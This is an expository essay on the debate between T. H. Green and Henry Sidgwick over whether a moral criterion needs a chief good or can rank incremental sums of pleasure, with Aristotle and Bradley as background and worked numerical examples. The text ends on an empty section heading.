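# Whether a moral criterion needs a single chief good or can rank incremental gains

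## Chief goods, sums of pleasure and tests of conduct

A criterion of conduct is a test that tells better actions from worse ones. Philosophers disagree about whether such a test needs a chief good, a single final good for whose sake people seek everything else, or only has to compare how much good each available action would add. T. H. Green and Henry Sidgwick debated this in the later nineteenth century, when they disagreed over whether the greatest possible sum of pleasures could be the end of human action.

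Suppose that happiness comes in units and that a woman must choose between two three-year jobs. The job near home would keep her moderately happy, at 5 units a year. The job abroad would give her 1 unit in a lonely first year, then 7 and 9 in the next two. A test that compares totals favours the job abroad, by 17 units to 15, while a test that compares the worst years favours the job near home, by 5 to 1.

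To conclude that she should go abroad, she needs a way to assign numbers to the happiness of years she has not yet lived, a justification for adding one year's happiness to another's, and a rule that she should choose the larger sum. It is less clear whether she needs anything more. She will never have all 17 units of happiness at once, since she will have 9 in the third year, when the other 8 will be over. Reaching 17 will not complete anything either, since her life will presumably go on. Green thought that such facts prevent a greatest sum of pleasures from being a chief good or a test of conduct, while Sidgwick thought they were no objection.

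### Green, Sidgwick and *The Methods of Ethics*

Thomas Hill Green (1836–82) taught at Balliol College, Oxford, and held the university's Whyte's chair of moral philosophy from 1877. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hill Green* presents him as the founding figure of British idealism, which held that reality depends on thought. His main ethical work, *Prolegomena to Ethics*, was published posthumously in 1883. Green had used most of it in lectures, but his editor, A. C. Bradley, reported that he had left twenty or thirty pages unwritten and had given no part a final revision. Bradley also divided the text into books and chapters and wrote the one-sentence summaries in its table of contents.

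Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900) attended Rugby School with Green and was his friend for a time, according to Skelton's entry *Sidgwick, Henry*. He spent his whole career at Cambridge. He published *The Methods of Ethics* in 1874 and kept revising it, with five editions appearing in his lifetime. Green's footnotes cite the second edition. The later editions answer the *Prolegomena*, but by then Green could not reply.

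Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* defines a "method of ethics" as any rational procedure for determining what individual human beings ought to do. He examines three that he finds mixed together in ordinary moral reasoning. Rational egoism tells each person to maximise his or her own happiness. Dogmatic intuitionism treats certain kinds of action as right in themselves, regardless of all or most of their consequences. Utilitarianism tells each person to maximise the happiness of everyone. Sidgwick wanted to see where each method leads when someone follows it consistently. By 1877 he was complaining that critics had taken him to be attacking two of the methods and defending the third.

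Sidgwick replies to Green in the part of the book on egoism. He sets aside whether it is reasonable to pursue one's own happiness and considers only what he calls intrinsic objections, those claiming that the method cannot obtain the results it aims at. He makes fairly light of the complaint that nobody could calculate all of an action's possible pleasures and pains. A general ordering a march attends to the most important circumstances and ignores the rest, and so does a physician advising a patient to move house. Green's objection goes deeper. If "the greatest possible sum of pleasures" means nothing, then the instruction to pursue it gives an agent no guidance, and better forecasting would not help. The objection would also count against hedonistic utilitarianism, which differs from egoism over whose pleasures to include but uses the same idea of a sum. Sidgwick reserves the word "decisive"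 for a different objection, Green's claim that nobody can conceive pleasure apart from its conditions. But the objection about sums would be just as fatal if a hedonistic method depends on a greatest sum in the sense Green attacks.

### The ancient idea of a chief good

The term "chief good" (in Latin *summum bonum*) refers to an idea from the opening of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle says that every art and every action seems to aim at some good. Medicine aims at health, shipbuilding at a vessel, and strategy at victory. Some of these aims serve others: people make bridles for the sake of riding, and a cavalry rides for the sake of winning. If people chose everything for the sake of something further, the series would never end and their desire would be "empty and vain". So if there is an end that people desire for its own sake, and they desire everything else for the sake of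 it, that end is the chief good. Aristotle adds that knowing it should help people to live well, as a target helps archers.

Later in the same book, Aristotle sets two conditions for the chief good. It must be final, meaning that people always choose it for itself and never for the sake of anything else. It must also be self-sufficient, meaning that by itself it makes life desirable and lacking in nothing. He thinks happiness meets both conditions, and he warns against counting it as one good among others, because adding even the smallest good would then make it more desirable. He describes happiness as activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, and adds that it requires a complete life, since one day does not make anyone happy.

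The definition sets an order among purposes without mentioning amounts. Happiness on Aristotle's account takes a lifetime, so his chief good is not obviously something that a person has all at once. Green uses "chief good" more narrowly, for something that a being can be conceived as possessing. Sidgwick prefers "ultimate good", meaning whatever is good or desirable in itself, whether or not anyone can have it all at once.

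The English word "end" adds a difficulty because it can mean either a goal that someone consciously pursues or a completion. Christopher Byrne's edition of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (2024) distinguishes these two senses in Aristotle's word *telos*. The two often coincide, as when a shipbuilder finishes a ship, but a person may pursue good health for decades without ever completing the pursuit. Sidgwick uses "end" for something a person rationally aims at for its own sake, and does not require a completion.

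### Pleasure, perfection and what a criterion is for

Hedonism can mean either of two claims. Psychological hedonism is the claim that people desire only pleasure. Ethical hedonism is the claim that only pleasure is good in itself. A climber, for example, might want to reach a summit and enjoy getting there. A psychological hedonist holds that she wanted only the enjoyment. An ethical hedonist can accept that she wanted the summit, but holds that the enjoyment gave the climb its value.

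Green read John Stuart Mill as accepting both psychological and ethical hedonism, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that reading disputable. Sidgwick rejected psychological hedonism but defended ethical hedonism. Some of Green's arguments against hedonism work only against someone who holds both views, so he needs different arguments against Sidgwick.

Green held a form of perfectionism, in which the good is the development or realisation of human capacities. He admitted that nobody can describe their complete realisation in detail, but thought that the virtues and achievements people already recognise show well enough what a fuller development would be. He held that pleasure accompanies this development but isn't what makes it good. He also conceded that his criterion and the utilitarian one would seldom give different advice in practice, provided that the utilitarian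 gave up psychological hedonism. He expected them to differ in exceptional cases, where the accepted moral rules no longer give guidance. One of his examples is a man who wonders whether he may go on spending so much time on music when others have claims on him.

That concession makes sense only if a criterion is different from a procedure for making daily decisions. Both also differ from an end. In medicine, the end is health. A hospital's criterion for comparing treatments might be the years of healthy life each is expected to give. A doctor's procedure on a night shift might be to follow a printed checklist, and she may do better by the criterion if she never thinks about it. The same distinctions apply in ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* gives the example of someone who believes that God wills the greatest happiness of all and has arranged the world so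 that enlightened self-interest produces it. This person would reason as an egoist from day to day, but the final justification would be utilitarian.

Green allowed that utilitarians mostly rely on established moral rules and apply their ultimate criterion directly only where the rules do not settle the matter. So it is no objection to the sum of pleasures as a criterion that the woman with two job offers would probably never calculate it. Green disputes that the sum could settle which job is better, even for someone with time to calculate.

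### Rankings, differences and greatest totals

A ranking puts options in order as better, worse or equal. It need not involve adding, and it may leave some pairs unranked. Suppose the woman is offered a third job, also abroad but in a city where she already has a friend. It would yield 3 units in the first year, then 7, then 9. She can rank it above the other job abroad without adding anything, because it is better in one year and equal in the other two. The same year-by-year comparison cannot rank either foreign job against the one near home, which is better in the first year and worse afterwards. If she refuses to trade one year against another, those pairs stay unranked.

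If she does add, the totals are 15, 17 and 19, so she can rank every pair of jobs and say by how much one beats the other. An incremental gain is the difference in total value between taking one available action and taking another. Compared with the job near home, the first job abroad gives a gain of 2 and the job near her friend gives a gain of 4.

A person can know an incremental gain without knowing the total. Suppose the woman has had 100 units of happiness so far and will have another 200 after these three years, whichever job she takes. Her lifetime totals are then 315 and 317 for the two original jobs, and the gain from going abroad is still 2. The gain is 2 even if she has no idea what the 100 and the 200 are. This works only because the choice does not affect the rest of her life. If a job changed her later happiness, the comparison would have to include those later years. Pain is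 subtracted from the total, so Sidgwick corrects Green's phrase to the greatest possible "surplus of pleasure over pain", though he says the correction makes no difference to the argument.

A greatest total is one that no available option exceeds, such as 19 among the three jobs. Any finite list of totals contains a greatest one, though two options may tie for it. An endless list may have no greatest total. If the woman could choose to live any whole number of extra years, each worth 1 unit, she could rank every pair of choices and state the exact difference between them. But there would be no greatest total, because she could always choose one more year.

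### Five things the demand could mean

"A criterion needs a chief good" can express at least five demands:

1. The good must be something that a being can possess at one time, as people possess good health or a settled character.
2. Goods enjoyed at different times must form a total, as monthly wages form a year's income.
3. There must be a greatest total, one that no other available total exceeds.
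4. The word "better" must presuppose an idea of the best, so that nobody can approve of one action over another without some notion, however vague, of a best state of things.
5. All goods must share one measure, a single scale on which to compare goods of different kinds.

These demands are independent of one another. A person may have the whole of a settled character on any given day, but it is hard to say what adding Monday's character to Tuesday's would mean. Wages, by contrast, add up over the year even if the earner spends each month's money before the next arrives. The extra years of life in the example above add up and share a measure, but they have no greatest total. A greatest total does not require adding across time. For example, a host might ask which of five seating plans would produce the most happiness among the guests at the moment the toast begins.

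Whether "better" requires an idea of the best is separate from all questions about sums. Anyone can taste which of two soups is saltier without an idea of the saltiest possible soup. But someone might say that calling one hand-drawn circle rounder than another relies on the idea of a perfect circle, even if a hand could always draw a rounder one. Whether "better" works like "saltier" or like "rounder" is a question about the word and the judgment it expresses, and we can't answer it with arithmetic. An idea of the best also doesn't provide a common measure. A man may be sure that the best life contains both friendship and knowledge and have no scale on which to weigh the two. Sidgwick starts from a common measure, since he provisionally assumes that people can compare feelings in general as more or less pleasant in some definite degree.

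Because the demands are separate, an argument about one may not affect the others. Showing that pleasures at different times can be added does not show that there is a greatest sum of them. Nor does the absence of a greatest sum imply that people cannot tell a larger sum from a smaller one, and Green himself grants that they can.

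## Green's case against a greatest sum of pleasures as the good

Green's argument against the greatest sum of pleasures as the good changed over time. In 1874 he denied that pleasures add up. In the *Prolegomena* he allowed that a person can add them in thought, but argued that someone who desired only pleasures could not desire a sum of them, and that no action could bring anyone nearer to a greatest possible sum. The argument about desire works only against psychological hedonists, while the other two arguments, if they succeed, also count against Sidgwick.

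### Feelings that end before the next begins

Green and T. H. Grose published an edition of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* in 1874. Green, in *Introductions to Books I and II of David Hume's Treatise*, spent many pages on Hume's predecessors, and he first attacked sums of pleasure while discussing John Locke. Locke had described happiness in its full extent as "the utmost pleasure we are capable of". Green asks what this utmost pleasure could be. It might be pleasure in general, but every actual pleasure is a particular feeling, such as the taste of a peach or relief at good news, and nobody has a further feeling of pleasure as such. Or it might be the total of all the enjoyments a person could have. Against the total he argues roughly as follows:

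1. A pleasant feeling exists only while someone is feeling it.
2. Each pleasant feeling is over before the next begins.
3. So a person never has several pleasures together, and someone who has had a million of them possesses no more of the good than someone who has had a thousand.
4. So pleasures, as feelings, do not add up to a whole, and their greatest sum is not something a person could have.

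He adds that "the greatest possible quantity of time" would mean just as little.

The comparison between a million pleasures and a thousand is fair if being better off means having more of the good now. The woman with the two job offers would then be no better off after three years abroad than after three years near home. The comparison is harder to accept as a judgment of how a life has gone, because the same reasoning implies that a man who has had a thousand migraines is no worse off, once the pain has stopped, than a man who has had one.

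To reach his conclusion, Green also needs the premise that things add up only if they exist together, which he doesn't defend in this passage. He gives up this premise in the *Prolegomena* when he says that a person can add successive pleasures in thought, though not in enjoyment.

### What someone who desires only pleasure can desire

In §§219–222 of the *Prolegomena*, Green starts from the fact that people criticise their own desires. A man may want another drink but judge that he shouldn't have it. Green thinks the man is comparing the drink with something he regards as good on the whole, and Green asks what that could be.

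One common answer is that it is the greatest sum of pleasures the man can imagine, so that the drink is bad because it would cost him more pleasure than it gives. People arrive at this answer, Green thinks, through psychological hedonism. If every desire is for some pleasure, then every good is a pleasure, and the greatest good must be the greatest quantity of pleasure. He replies that psychological hedonism leads to the opposite conclusion:

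1. Suppose that people desire only pleasures, so that every desire is for some pleasant feeling that a person remembers or imagines.
2. A sum of pleasures is not a pleasant feeling. People feel pleasures one after another and never feel the sum.
3. Nobody can imagine feeling something that is not a possible feeling.
4. So, if people desire only pleasures, nobody can desire a sum of pleasures.

The woman can look forward to a particular dinner with friends in her third year abroad, but not to the feeling of 17 units, because there is no such feeling. If she could desire only feelings she can imagine, "the greatest pleasure" would have to mean the most intense single pleasure.

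Green's conclusion depends on the supposition that people desire only pleasures. He does not deny that people want long series of pleasures, or that someone might turn down a pleasure for the sake of such a series. He thinks they can do so only because they also have another kind of desire. A person who wants a pleasant decade must think of herself as the same person throughout it and want to satisfy that person, which is different from wanting any feeling she can picture. Green made a similar point in 1874, when he wrote that without the thought of oneself as a lasting subject, people would take each pleasure as it came and could never ask whether they might have had more.

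Anyone who desires a greatest sum of pleasures is a counterexample to psychological hedonism, the theory that made the greatest sum seem the obvious good. This is a strong argument against the narrow form of the theory, which says that every desire is for an imagined feeling. A psychological hedonist could instead make the looser claim that people want their lives to contain pleasure. But Green could reply that, because this desire is about a whole life, it includes the concern for a lasting self that he says the theory leaves out.

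Green later concedes, in §358, that the argument has no force against people such as Sidgwick, who use the greatest sum of pleasures only as a criterion and do not hold that all desire is for imagined pleasure.

### A good for a self that lasts

Green thinks that even if people can desire a series of pleasures, they would be wrong to think it would satisfy them. When a man satisfies a desire, the desire ends but he remains, and he soon wants something else. Thinking about this gives him the idea of something that would satisfy *him*, as opposed to one desire after another. Since he outlasts each of his feelings, he looks for a good that lasts too. A series of pleasures gives him one pleasure at each stage and none when it is over. Lengthening the series doesn't help, because a man enjoying something for the thousandth time has no more pleasure than he had the first time, and he may have less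 if novelty was part of the charm.

Green demands that the good be something a person can possess because he thinks a person's true good must satisfy a self that persists, and that only something with some permanence can do this. He thinks pleasures have no permanence, so he concludes that a sum of pleasures consists of goods that nobody can possess or even come closer to possessing.

In §228 Green considers the objection, which Sidgwick would also press, that people who can't enjoy the greatest sum all at once could still want to enjoy it bit by bit. Green agrees that a man may want many pleasures in succession, but denies that their sum attracts him. The man thinks of himself as continuing to live enjoyably, without asking how many pleasures this will involve. If he turns down a pleasure for the sake of later ones, he wants to avoid an unnecessary break in an enjoyable life and doesn't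 compare totals.

The two ways of thinking can lead to different choices. A woman who cared most about keeping her life enjoyable throughout might turn down the job abroad because of its lonely first year, even though it would bring her more pleasure in total. Green may be right that many people think this way, but a claim about what usually moves people does not rule out someone caring about the total.

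Green doubts that the thought of an enjoyable future influences conduct much, because it is too vague to outweigh an intense pleasure close at hand. He thinks people resist such pleasures out of an interest in something other than pleasure. His main example is the welfare of a family. A father who works to provide for his children expects to enjoy seeing them do well, but he expects this because he already cares about them. If he came to care only about the enjoyment, he would lose the interest that produces it. He may also work for things that will happen only after his death. Green says such a man thinks of himself as living on in the family.

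Green extends this to nations, states and churches, and infers that a person's lasting good is always a social good. He therefore rejects the division of moral motives into self-love and benevolence. If a man can think of his own good as lasting only by identifying himself with others, then he is already seeking their good when he seeks his own.

Green's other examples include improving a town's sanitation and writing a book on an abstruse subject. Unlike enjoyments, such achievements build up. A sewer laid last year still works this year, and next year's sewer adds to it. Someone who cares about the town can therefore look forward to what Green calls "a lasting and accumulating possession", and see each improvement as bringing him nearer to his good.

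Many thoughtful people told Green that by their true good they meant a greatest sum of pleasures. He thought they misunderstood their own desires. Someone who wants to finish a piece of work often thinks how pleasant it will be to have finished, and then mistakes the desire to finish for a desire for that pleasure. Green acknowledged that Sidgwick did not make this mistake, so he guessed at another explanation, while admitting that it might be unfair to attribute to Sidgwick a line of thought he would disown. Perhaps Sidgwick really thought of the ultimate good as whatever would satisfy reason, found this too circular to state, and chose universal pleasure because he could describe it without mentioning reason.

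The weakest part of Green's argument is the premise that only a lasting object can satisfy a lasting person. An old woman may be satisfied with her life because of years that are over, including years that left nothing behind. Green would reply that she values those years for what she cared about and did in them. That may often be true, but this reply shifts the argument from how long a good lasts to what kind of good it is.

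### A total that is never complete

Near the end of the *Prolegomena*, in §§358–359, Green turns to utilitarians who have given up psychological hedonism and use the greatest sum of pleasures only to judge actions. He allows them a good deal. Everyone knows the difference between a longer run of pleasures and a shorter one, between more intense pleasures and weaker ones, and between a run with many painful interruptions and a run with few. Everyone can also tell a larger number of people from a smaller one. So "more pleasure for more beings" has a definite meaning. He denies that this gives anyone the idea of a *greatest possible* sum:

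1. The sum of pleasures can go on increasing for as long as there are beings capable of pleasure, so it is never complete while they exist.
2. So no sum is the greatest possible, just as no quantity of time is.
3. If an end has no point of completion, nothing brings anyone nearer to it.
4. A criterion has to distinguish actions that bring people nearer to the end from actions that do not.
5. So the greatest possible sum of pleasures cannot be a criterion.

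Green calls a greatest sum of pleasures an end that "for ever recedes". A builder who has to lay 1,000 bricks has 983 left after laying 17. If the wall has no top row, laying 17 bricks makes it taller but leaves just as much to build. Similarly, the job abroad gives the woman 2 more units of pleasure than the job near home, but brings her no closer to a greatest sum.

Green's argument depends most on what he requires of a criterion. If a criterion must measure how far people are from a final goal, a goal with no final point can't provide one. But if it only has to tell better actions from worse, the comparisons Green has just allowed seem to be enough, as Sidgwick replied.

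Green recognizes that utilitarians might have no chief good in mind and merely approve of one action over another because it tends to give more pleasure to more beings. He asks whether such approval would mean anything. He accepts that people can intelligibly *want* a larger sum of pleasure, for themselves or for others. But to approve of that desire is to judge "in a calm hour" that it is reasonable, and he thinks nobody can do this without some ideal of a best state of existence, "however indeterminate". He says only that approval without such an ideal "would seem impossible", and gives no further argument. If the difficulty is real, it also applies to goods other than pleasure, as when someone approves of an action because it would increase knowledge.

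Since utilitarians do approve of actions, Green concludes that they must have some ideal in mind. In §360 he suggests that this ideal is a society in which everyone lives as pleasantly as possible and nobody gains at another's expense. On this reading, a utilitarian who talks of increasing the stock of enjoyments means that more people should live pleasantly or with fewer interruptions from pain, not that a thousand pleasures are a greater good than nine hundred of the same intensity. This reading may describe what many reformers wanted, but it does not fit Sidgwick, who meant to compare totals.

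Green's own ideal invites a similar objection, that it too recedes, because he says that the full realisation of human capacities is never reached and that people's idea of it is never final. Part of his answer is that a good act is already a share of the good. Someone who gives up a pleasure for others is already exercising the character that the ideal consists in, so the sacrifice counts as progress whatever happens next.

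The rest of Green's answer is metaphysical. He holds that human development cannot go on to infinity and must end in an eternal state of being. He also holds that an eternal mind already contains the complete realisation of the capacities people develop over time. On that view there is a definite end to approach, even though nobody can describe it. A reader who doesn't believe in the eternal mind has less reason to think Green's ideal is easier to approach than the utilitarian's.

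### Bradley's perishing series

F. H. Bradley, another Oxford idealist, published a similar argument in 1876, between Green's two works. It appears in the third essay of *Ethical Studies*, on "pleasure for pleasure's sake", and in a footnote he credits Green's introduction to Hume with making the point about sums clear. Bradley thinks that a practical end has to be a definite whole that people can carry out in their lives, and that pleasures form only an "infinite perishing series". Each pleasure seems to be what the person wanted when it arrives, but then it goes and the person is no more satisfied than before.

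Bradley goes further than Green and calls the sum of all pleasures self-contradictory. He argues that the sum is unfinished while a person is alive, because another pleasure may still come, and that once it is finished the person is dead. Specifying how many pleasures the sum should include doesn't help, because one more could be added to any finite number and nobody reaches an infinite number. If the hedonist settles for as much pleasure as a person can get, Bradley replies that everyone is then perfectly happy all the time, because on the hedonist's own theory people always take what seems to be the greatest pleasure. This reply assumes psychological hedonism, which Sidgwick rejected, so he could ignore it.

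Bradley accepts that "get all you can" is often a sensible instruction. He imagines telling a boy to fetch all the apples he can carry from a room. This makes sense because the boy can carry only a definite number, and he has finished when he has brought them out. With pleasures, Bradley says, the task ends only at death, and the person no longer has the earlier pleasures.

The example requires both that the task has an end and that the boy still has the apples when he reaches it. If he eats each apple as he picks it up, he will have nothing to bring out, but he can still tell whether he has eaten six or four. Bradley himself separates the two requirements when he says that the sum would remain unfinished even if past pleasures did not disappear. Green's demand for a lasting good depends much more on the disappearance of past pleasures.

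Green and Bradley also differ over whose pleasures they start with. Green's argument about the receding end concerns the total pleasure of all sentient beings, which keeps growing as long as those beings live. Bradley begins with one person trying to be happy, then says that the greatest sum for all sentient beings is even less possible.

Green also considers whether happiness could consist in an increase of pleasure. He objects that no steady condition would then count as happy, and that one person could be happier than another only if their pleasure increased faster. This is a good objection to measuring happiness by its growth over time, but it does not apply to incremental gains. Three years at 5 units each are better by 3 units than three years at 4 units each, though neither life improves from one year to the next.

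Nearly fifty years later, Bradley withdrew part of the argument. In 1924 he began notes for a second edition, which came out in 1927, after his death. In one, he calls his treatment of pleasure "unsatisfactory". He says he had wrongly inferred that a hedonist's end must be momentary from the fact that pleasures exist only as passing feelings. He restates the end as a state of things that would produce the greatest surplus of pleasure within our power, over whatever period we can foresee.

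In this version, nobody has to possess the surplus at one time, and "within our power" limits the comparison to what people can bring about. Bradley adds that every moral theory needs the idea of a period of existence, since without it growth towards perfection would make no sense either. He still rejects hedonism because it considers pleasure apart from everything else in life, and he thinks people want "something like a whole".

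## Sidgwick's reply that an end can be attained in parts

The version of hedonism in Bradley's late notes is close to what Sidgwick had defended for decades. Sidgwick thought Green had misunderstood what an end is. He held that a person can rationally aim at something that is attained in parts and never exists all at once. Most of his reply is in about two pages of *The Methods of Ethics* (Book II, chapter 3), and he adds a footnote on the term "chief good" much later in the book.

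### Choosing between series of feelings

Sidgwick defends a method in which someone who wants to be as happy as possible pictures the series of feelings that each available course of action would bring, judges which series is preferable on the whole, allowing for probabilities, and acts on that judgment. He defines pleasure as any feeling that a person finds desirable while having it, considered simply as a feeling.

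Suppose a man has three weeks' leave. Plan A is a walking holiday with an old friend, worth 4 units of happiness each week. Plan B is a week at a music festival, worth 7 units, followed by two weeks at home, worth 2 units each. Plan A gives him 12 units in total and plan B gives him 11, so he should go walking, even though he would not have 12 or 11 units in any one week. The totals give him a single answer, whereas comparing the plans at a given time would favour plan B in the first week, plan A in the second and third, and neither once he was back at work.

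Sidgwick says the method requires pleasures and pains to have definite quantitative relations to one another, since otherwise they could not be parts of a total that anyone tries to maximize. In *A Supplement to the First Edition of the Methods of Ethics* (1877), he inferred from this that a weaker pleasure can balance a stronger one by lasting longer.

Sidgwick doubted that people could measure pleasures as finely as the example requires. He calls the objections about comparing pleasures accurately "more serious" than the ones he has just answered. In the seventh edition of *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) reports that he often could not tell which of two dishes or wines he had enjoyed more, and that he got definite results only when the difference was large. In 1877 he had said that he made such comparisons daily "with complete practical reliance on their results", but the later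 text omits the word "complete". He might well be unable to detect a difference of 12 to 11. But Green's objection, which Sidgwick thinks he can dispose of, would still arise even if the man knew all six numbers exactly.

### Hours, days and pleasures

Before he discusses sums, Sidgwick answers Green's claim that nobody can conceive pleasure apart from its conditions. If Green means only that every pleasure depends on circumstances, Sidgwick agrees, but he thinks this does not prevent comparison. A tragedy and a farce fill the mind with very different thoughts, but a person can still be confident about which will be more enjoyable. Sidgwick had made the same point with angles in 1877. Nobody can think of an angle without sides, but anyone can see that one angle is larger than another without comparing the lengths of their sides.

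Sidgwick then takes up Green's 1874 claim that pleasures do not add up. The claim seems to rest on the fact that one feeling has ended by the time another starts. Sidgwick points out that the same is true of the parts of time, yet it would be absurd to say that nobody can add hours, days or years. The man's leave, for example, lasts twenty-one days, although no two of those days coincide.

This is a good answer to Green's first argument, which needed the premise that things add up only if they exist together, because a single counterexample defeats that premise. But it does not show that pleasures add up. People can add hours only because they have a unit of duration, and Sidgwick has assumed from the start that pleasures have something similar. Green had also written that "the greatest possible quantity of time" means nothing, and the comparison with time helps him there, since twenty-one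 days are more than twenty but there is no greatest number of days.

Sidgwick suspects that Green may have noticed the difficulty about time before he wrote the *Prolegomena*, because there Green allows that people can add pleasures in thought and denies only that they can add them "in enjoyment or imagination of enjoyment". Sidgwick replies that adding them in thought is all a hedonist needs. No hedonist ever expected to enjoy his whole happiness at once, or wanted to imagine doing so. The man on leave has to imagine each of the weeks and then compare 12 with 11, but he does not have to imagine a feeling with a strength of 12.

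Green made his concession while arguing against psychological hedonists, and Sidgwick's reply would not help them, because a total of 12 is still not a feeling that anyone can imagine having. Green's argument about desire therefore still stands, but Sidgwick can accept its conclusion, since he too rejects psychological hedonism.

Sidgwick's correction of "sum of pleasures" to "surplus of pleasure over pain" can change a decision. If the figures above count only pleasures, and blisters cause the man 3 units of pain in the second week of walking, plan A's total falls from 12 to 9 and plan B, at 11, becomes the better plan. The correction doesn't affect the dispute with Green, because pains pass just as pleasures do, and anyone who can add up pleasures can also subtract pains. Nor does a hedonist have to believe that life contains more pleasure than pain, since negative totals can be ranked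 too, with −5 better than −8. Sidgwick notes that a pessimist who thinks pain always outweighs pleasure could still reasonably try to minimize the pain.

### An end that is not a goal

In the *Prolegomena*, Green requires a criterion to distinguish actions that bring people nearer to the end from those that do not. Sidgwick answers that a criterion must do this only if an end has to be a "goal or consummation", which people approach gradually and then reach all at once. A mountain summit is an end in that sense, because a climber halfway up has attained no part of it and attains all of it with her last step.

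Sidgwick says that ethical writers do not ordinarily use the word "end" in this way, though he names none of them. He uses it to mean an object of rational aim that someone seeks for itself and not as a means to anything further, "whether attained in successive parts or not". A woman who goes to hear a symphony has an end of this kind. She attains it bar by bar, and it would be odd to say that she never attained it because the first movement was over before the last chord.

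This definition keeps Aristotle's condition that people choose the chief good for itself and not for the sake of anything else. It drops his condition of self-sufficiency and does not require that everything else be for the sake of one end, so it is a much weaker notion than a chief good. Green could still object that a symphony finishes, whereas the pursuit of pleasure continues until death.

As long as a person's immediate action can make the prospective balance of pleasure over pain greater or less, Sidgwick sees no reason why maximum happiness, even if never fully attained, should not be "as serviceable a criterion of conduct" as a chief good that someone could possess all at once or independently of time. He adds in a footnote that Green himself seems to admit that actions can affect this balance. Green had written that the measures needed to encourage good character also tend to make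 life more pleasant on the whole, and that neglecting certain duties would cause "an overbalance of pain". To make these claims, Green must have compared balances of pleasure and pain, as the hedonist does.

The condition would fail only if every course of action led to the same balance, since a person could not then use the balance to choose between them. The man with three weeks' leave can see that plan A is better by 1 unit. He can choose it on that basis even though he cannot say how close either plan brings him to the greatest possible happiness.

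Sidgwick seems to be right here. Green's demand that a criterion measure progress towards completion comes from his picture of an end as something that can be complete. He gives no separate reason why a test of better and worse must measure such progress. Even someone who could possess her chief good all at once would need to know which of two actions served it better, and if neither would bring her all of it, she would have to compare partial results.

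### Whether passing pleasures are worth less

Sidgwick says that attaining happiness in parts makes no difference unless the passing of pleasures makes them less pleasant. In the next section of the chapter, he considers whether it does. People might enjoy a pleasure less because they know it will end, or feel pain afterwards because it has ended, and deliberately pursuing pleasure might make them more aware that pleasures pass. If experience showed that it did, he would count this as a relevant objection to egoistic hedonism.

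If the man on the walking holiday keeps noticing how fast the time is going, and loses half a unit of happiness each week, plan A gives him 10.5 units, which is less than the 11 from plan B. The passing of pleasure then changes the ranking by changing the amounts of happiness, but he can still add those amounts.

Sidgwick's evidence is mainly his own experience. He is not seriously discontented that pleasures pass, as long as he can look forward to others as good, or even to any substantial amount of pleasure. He agrees that most people get much of their happiness from knowing that they have "relatively permanent" sources of pleasure, such as wealth, family, friends, knowledge, and a lively interest in the wellbeing of other people or of institutions. A sensible hedonist would pursue these sources because they produce pleasure repeatedly. Sidgwick could describe Green's examples of the father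 providing for his children and the reformer improving the drains as people with unusually reliable sources of happiness.

Green would object that such people do not care about their families or towns for the sake of the pleasure, and would lose the pleasure if they did. Sidgwick partly agrees, because much of people's pleasure comes from satisfying desires for other things, and a person absorbed in self-love may let those desires weaken. He concludes that egoistic hedonism is "practically self-limiting", since to get the most happiness a person should often stop thinking about happiness and become interested in something else. He calls this the fundamental paradox of egoistic hedonism, but thinks people make this shift easily enough, as when players in a game forget that they are playing for amusement. Even a man who began by caring only about his own pleasure could usually come to care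 about other things by working at them.

Sidgwick admits one exception. Some people hold that love or religious devotion at its highest requires complete self-sacrifice. A rational egoist cannot be willing to give up his own happiness altogether, so he misses whatever pleasure accompanies that state. Sidgwick thinks the state is too rare to count for much in ordinary estimates of happiness, but this is a judgment about how people live and could be wrong.

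Sidgwick's reply may address an objection that Green was not making. Sidgwick concedes that Green never clearly says that passing pleasures are less pleasant. Green had said that a succession of pleasures cannot satisfy a self that lasts, and he distinguished self-satisfaction from pleasure. Sidgwick supposes that a person who fails to find self-satisfaction will feel disappointed, and he counts that disappointment as pain. But on Green's view a man could have a full and pleasant life, feel no disappointment, and still lack what is truly good for him. Whether that is so depends on what is good, a question Sidgwick deliberately left for later in the book.

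### From "chief good" to "ultimate good"

In the fourteenth chapter of Book III, Sidgwick stops using the term "chief good" for happiness and explains why in a footnote. Certain writers had objected that a chief good must be something a being could possess whole, whereas people can have happiness only a part at a time. Sidgwick says that any plausibility this objection has comes from the exact wording of the phrase "a chief good". He allows that the phrase may not suit happiness, so he uses "ultimate good" instead. But he sees "no shadow of reason" why something good in itself, and not merely as a means, should have to be something a person can possess all at once.

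Sidgwick adds that he can understand why someone might aspire to a good that could be had all at once. But he finds it hardly surprising that human beings, while they live in time, attain their good in successive parts.

Green's objection is not only about words, so changing the term would settle little. He thought the human self shares in an eternal mind, so he would not accept that the self's living in time determines what its good must be like. Sidgwick has shown that being good in itself does not mean being possessed at one time. To show that the human good could never be something lasting, he would also have to argue against Green's account of the self, which he does not attempt here.

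In his account of prudence, one chapter earlier, Sidgwick also treats a person's good on the whole as a mathematical whole whose parts come at different moments of a life. He derives the principle that "Hereafter (as such) is to be regarded as much as Now". By this principle, the man on leave should not prefer the festival just because its best week comes first, though he may give that week more weight if he is surer of enjoying it. Sidgwick says that the principle does not depend on hedonism and applies to any good that a person can add up over a lifetime. Someone who thought knowledge was the good could use it to decide when to study. Green could reply that he does not think of the good as a mathematical whole.

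A settled character seems the best example of a good that someone possesses all at once, since a brave woman is brave even while she sleeps. In *Sidgwick on Virtue*, Shaver (2008) explains that Sidgwick thought people value such dispositions only for the feelings or actions in which they appear. On this view, the value of her courage also comes in successive parts, whenever she acts or feels bravely. Shaver thinks Sidgwick might be mistaken, because we might think better of someone who would feel sorrow at another person's pain than of someone who would not, even if neither ever met anyone in pain. But Shaver adds that many people will see no value in a disposition that is never used.

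Sidgwick himself felt some of the attraction of a lasting good. Later in the same chapter, he calls one person's happiness an unsatisfactory supreme aim, partly because it is brief and "so shifting and insecure while it lasts". The happiness of all sentient beings, present and future, seems to him vast enough to satisfy the imagination and comparatively secure. He does not say that anyone could possess it, and its parts are even more scattered than those of one person's happiness.

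### How the reply changed between editions

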